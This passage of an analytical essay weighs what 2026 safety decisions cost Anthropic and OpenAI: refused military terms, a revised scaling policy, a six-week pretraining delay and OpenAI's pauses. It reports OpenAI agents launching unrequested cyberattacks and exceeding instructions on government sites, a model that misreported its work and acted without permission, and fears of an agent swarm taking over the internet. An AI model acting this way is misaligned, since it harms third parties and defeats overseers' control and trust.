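4. Could the lab reverse the choice? It risks less if it can change its mind next month.
5. What would a purely commercial firm have done? If it would have made the same choice, the case is weak evidence that the lab will pay for safety.

### Anthropic's refusal of military terms

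Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", Nolan reports. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

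The direct loss was probably small. A defence contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, or just over 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The indirect loss is impossible to measure but could be much larger, since the prospectus warns that customers may put off buying Claude or demand extra protection in their contracts. Still, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so the ban didn't threaten its survival.

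Anthropic acted alone in refusing the military's terms. Even if it accepted them now, only the government or the courts could lift the ban. A purely commercial firm would probably have accepted, unless it expected the refusal to win it more customers and staff elsewhere. Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that a lab will lose business on principle. It is much weaker evidence about growth, because the dispute was over how a customer could use a model, and Anthropic could refuse the terms without slowing its training.

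### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause training if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

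That argument may be correct, but the revision gave up no revenue. It removed a promise that could have become very expensive, which a purely commercial firm would also have wanted to do. A cash shortage is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic raised $110.8 billion from financing in the same half-year. Fear of rivals fits better, and it is the reason Anthropic gave.

### Amodei's call for everyone to slow down

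Seven months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

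Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Outside evaluators may be useful, but they don't delay a model by themselves. Slowing down depended on other companies and governments, and Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In September, then, he was asking for conditions in which caution would cost Anthropic little.

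Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that it matters less to him than his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and Karpf notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks the proposals favour Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they hindered it. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, whereas evaluators invited by a lab depend on its goodwill. If those evaluators earn a fifth of what the lab's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

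The objection about evaluators seems strong. The one about going public seems weaker, because the offering gave Anthropic cash that makes a long delay easier to survive. Amodei's later proposals also go beyond self-regulation. In November he called for a federal law that would let the government block a model's training as well as its release.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was slowing down without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). No incident had prompted the decision.

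*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability research to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior people in capability research. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a legal speed limit.

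Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The financial cost looks small. If the next model arrived six weeks late and revenue fell during those weeks at 20% a quarter, the middle rate used earlier for a lab with no new model to sell, Anthropic would lose about $0.4 billion, less than 0.2% of its reserve. The paused releases and the transfers add to the cost, but Anthropic had a new flagship on sale that month, and the 100 people transferred are about 2% of its staff.

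According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The rise suggests that a listed lab can announce a short delay without its share price collapsing, though other news may explain much of it.

The delay may also do little to slow the technology. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues, so it can presumably start the run in January with better methods. The delay could still have a larger benefit if Anthropic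 uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal.

The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept applying it to every new model that advanced the frontier. In the same group's modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

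Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Records of which jobs ran on Anthropic's chips could answer that. Another commenter pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by waiting than it would have in the spring.

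The delay is also easy to reverse, and a purely commercial firm might have waited for better security too. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. An extension would be better evidence than the original delay, especially if OpenAI had released a stronger model by then.

### The essay and the prospectus

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The prospectus, published five weeks earlier, is more guarded. As Mowshowitz reads it, embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic would adopt without the rest of the industry. He also thinks the document plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

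The two statements are compatible. Refusing the military's terms cost Anthropic revenue, and the November delay may shrink its lead, so the company has done slightly more on its own than the prospectus suggested. But it hasn't offered to slow down for long while its rivals continue. The statements also differ because the prospectus had to reassure investors that the company wouldn't sacrifice much, while its chief executive, who was asking Congress for new laws, had a reason to stress what it had already sacrificed.

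Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's record is as consistent as Amodei implies. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its choice in ways that aren't obvious.

### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI has much less money to spare, so its decisions are a harder test. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company halted development in July 2026 after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it said it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack capabilities (*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, and the model sold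 very well.

In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, the agents found already public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

Two days after the report of that pause, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) calls this a delay. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company dropped the release altogether and turned to making later, more capable models safer. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks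 without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking users for permission, sometimes with tools that might be unsafe.

OpenAI didn't release its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, until 17 November, so it had no new flagship during two months when its annualized revenue stayed flat. If GPT-6.1 Astra had raised that revenue by a tenth for six weeks, it would have added about $0.6 billion, roughly 4% of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter. Forgoing that much matters to a company struggling to raise money, but it doesn't determine whether the company survives.

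A purely commercial firm might well have cancelled the release too. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, and another scandal would have come at a bad time, because AI executives were meeting President Trump the next day. Customers would have been much less likely to notice the closure of the Superalignment team in May 2024, which is the clearest cut to OpenAI's safety work that can be dated. The two decisions fit the idea that a lab under pressure protects reliability first, but they came more than two years apart and are weak evidence for it.

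### What staff at both labs fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of what a release might mean said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

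OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This isn't yet a cost by the first of the five questions, because OpenAI named no launch it had given up. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the pretraining delay, which Amodei described in full six days later.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would reduce a lab's revenue without necessarily slowing its research. The lab could keep competing by training on the chips that would have served customers and using its best model to help build the next one, but it would depend even more on investors. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

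### The race to the top

Amodei is more hopeful about what caution costs. He describes a "race to the top", in which a lab that adopts a responsible practice attracts people who care about it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing those people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

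If he is right, caution gives a lab better staff, which offsets part of the cost, and a lab acting alone can change what rivals do. The spread of embedded evaluators may be an example of such influence, since the White House accord recommended similar steps within weeks of Anthropic's commitment. But the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the whole industry by then, so the accord might have included them anyway.

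The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to expand. Amodei believes a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Amodei concedes that the method works to some extent from second place, so Mowshowitz thinks running both races is a bad trade-off. He also worries that people who want to work at Anthropic may praise its practices because they are expected to, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

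One LessWrong commenter defends Anthropic's position with hypothetical odds. Suppose AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it quickly and a 60% chance if another lab does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. A lab that reasons this way can delay if it keeps its place, but it will not accept a delay that gives the lead to a lab it trusts less. Anthropic's actions so far are consistent with this reasoning, but the conclusion depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals.

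### Why a year costs more than nine times six weeks

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, which would probably require an agreement with China. The next table estimates what longer delays would cost Anthropic if no other lab slowed down. In these estimates, revenue starts at the third-quarter level and falls by 20% a quarter until Anthropic releases the new model.

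| Length of delay | Revenue lost during the delay | Fall in revenue by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $0.4 billion | 10% |
| Six months | $7 billion | 36% |
| One year | $23 billion | 59% |
| Two years | $73 billion | 83% |

A year costs nearly sixty times as much as six weeks, though it is only about nine times as long, because customers who leave in the first months are still gone in the later ones. If Anthropic paid for all the compute it has ordered, after two years it would have about $80 billion of its $250 billion reserve left, and its business would be a sixth of its present size. Unless customers came back, the money would run out about seven months later.

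These figures probably overstate the losses of a lab that delays only pretraining, because it could keep improving its existing models, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. The losses would also be much smaller if rivals waited too. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that they can afford to act alone for several weeks, but waiting the year or two that Amodei hopes for would be a much bigger sacrifice, and no lab has yet come close to doing so.
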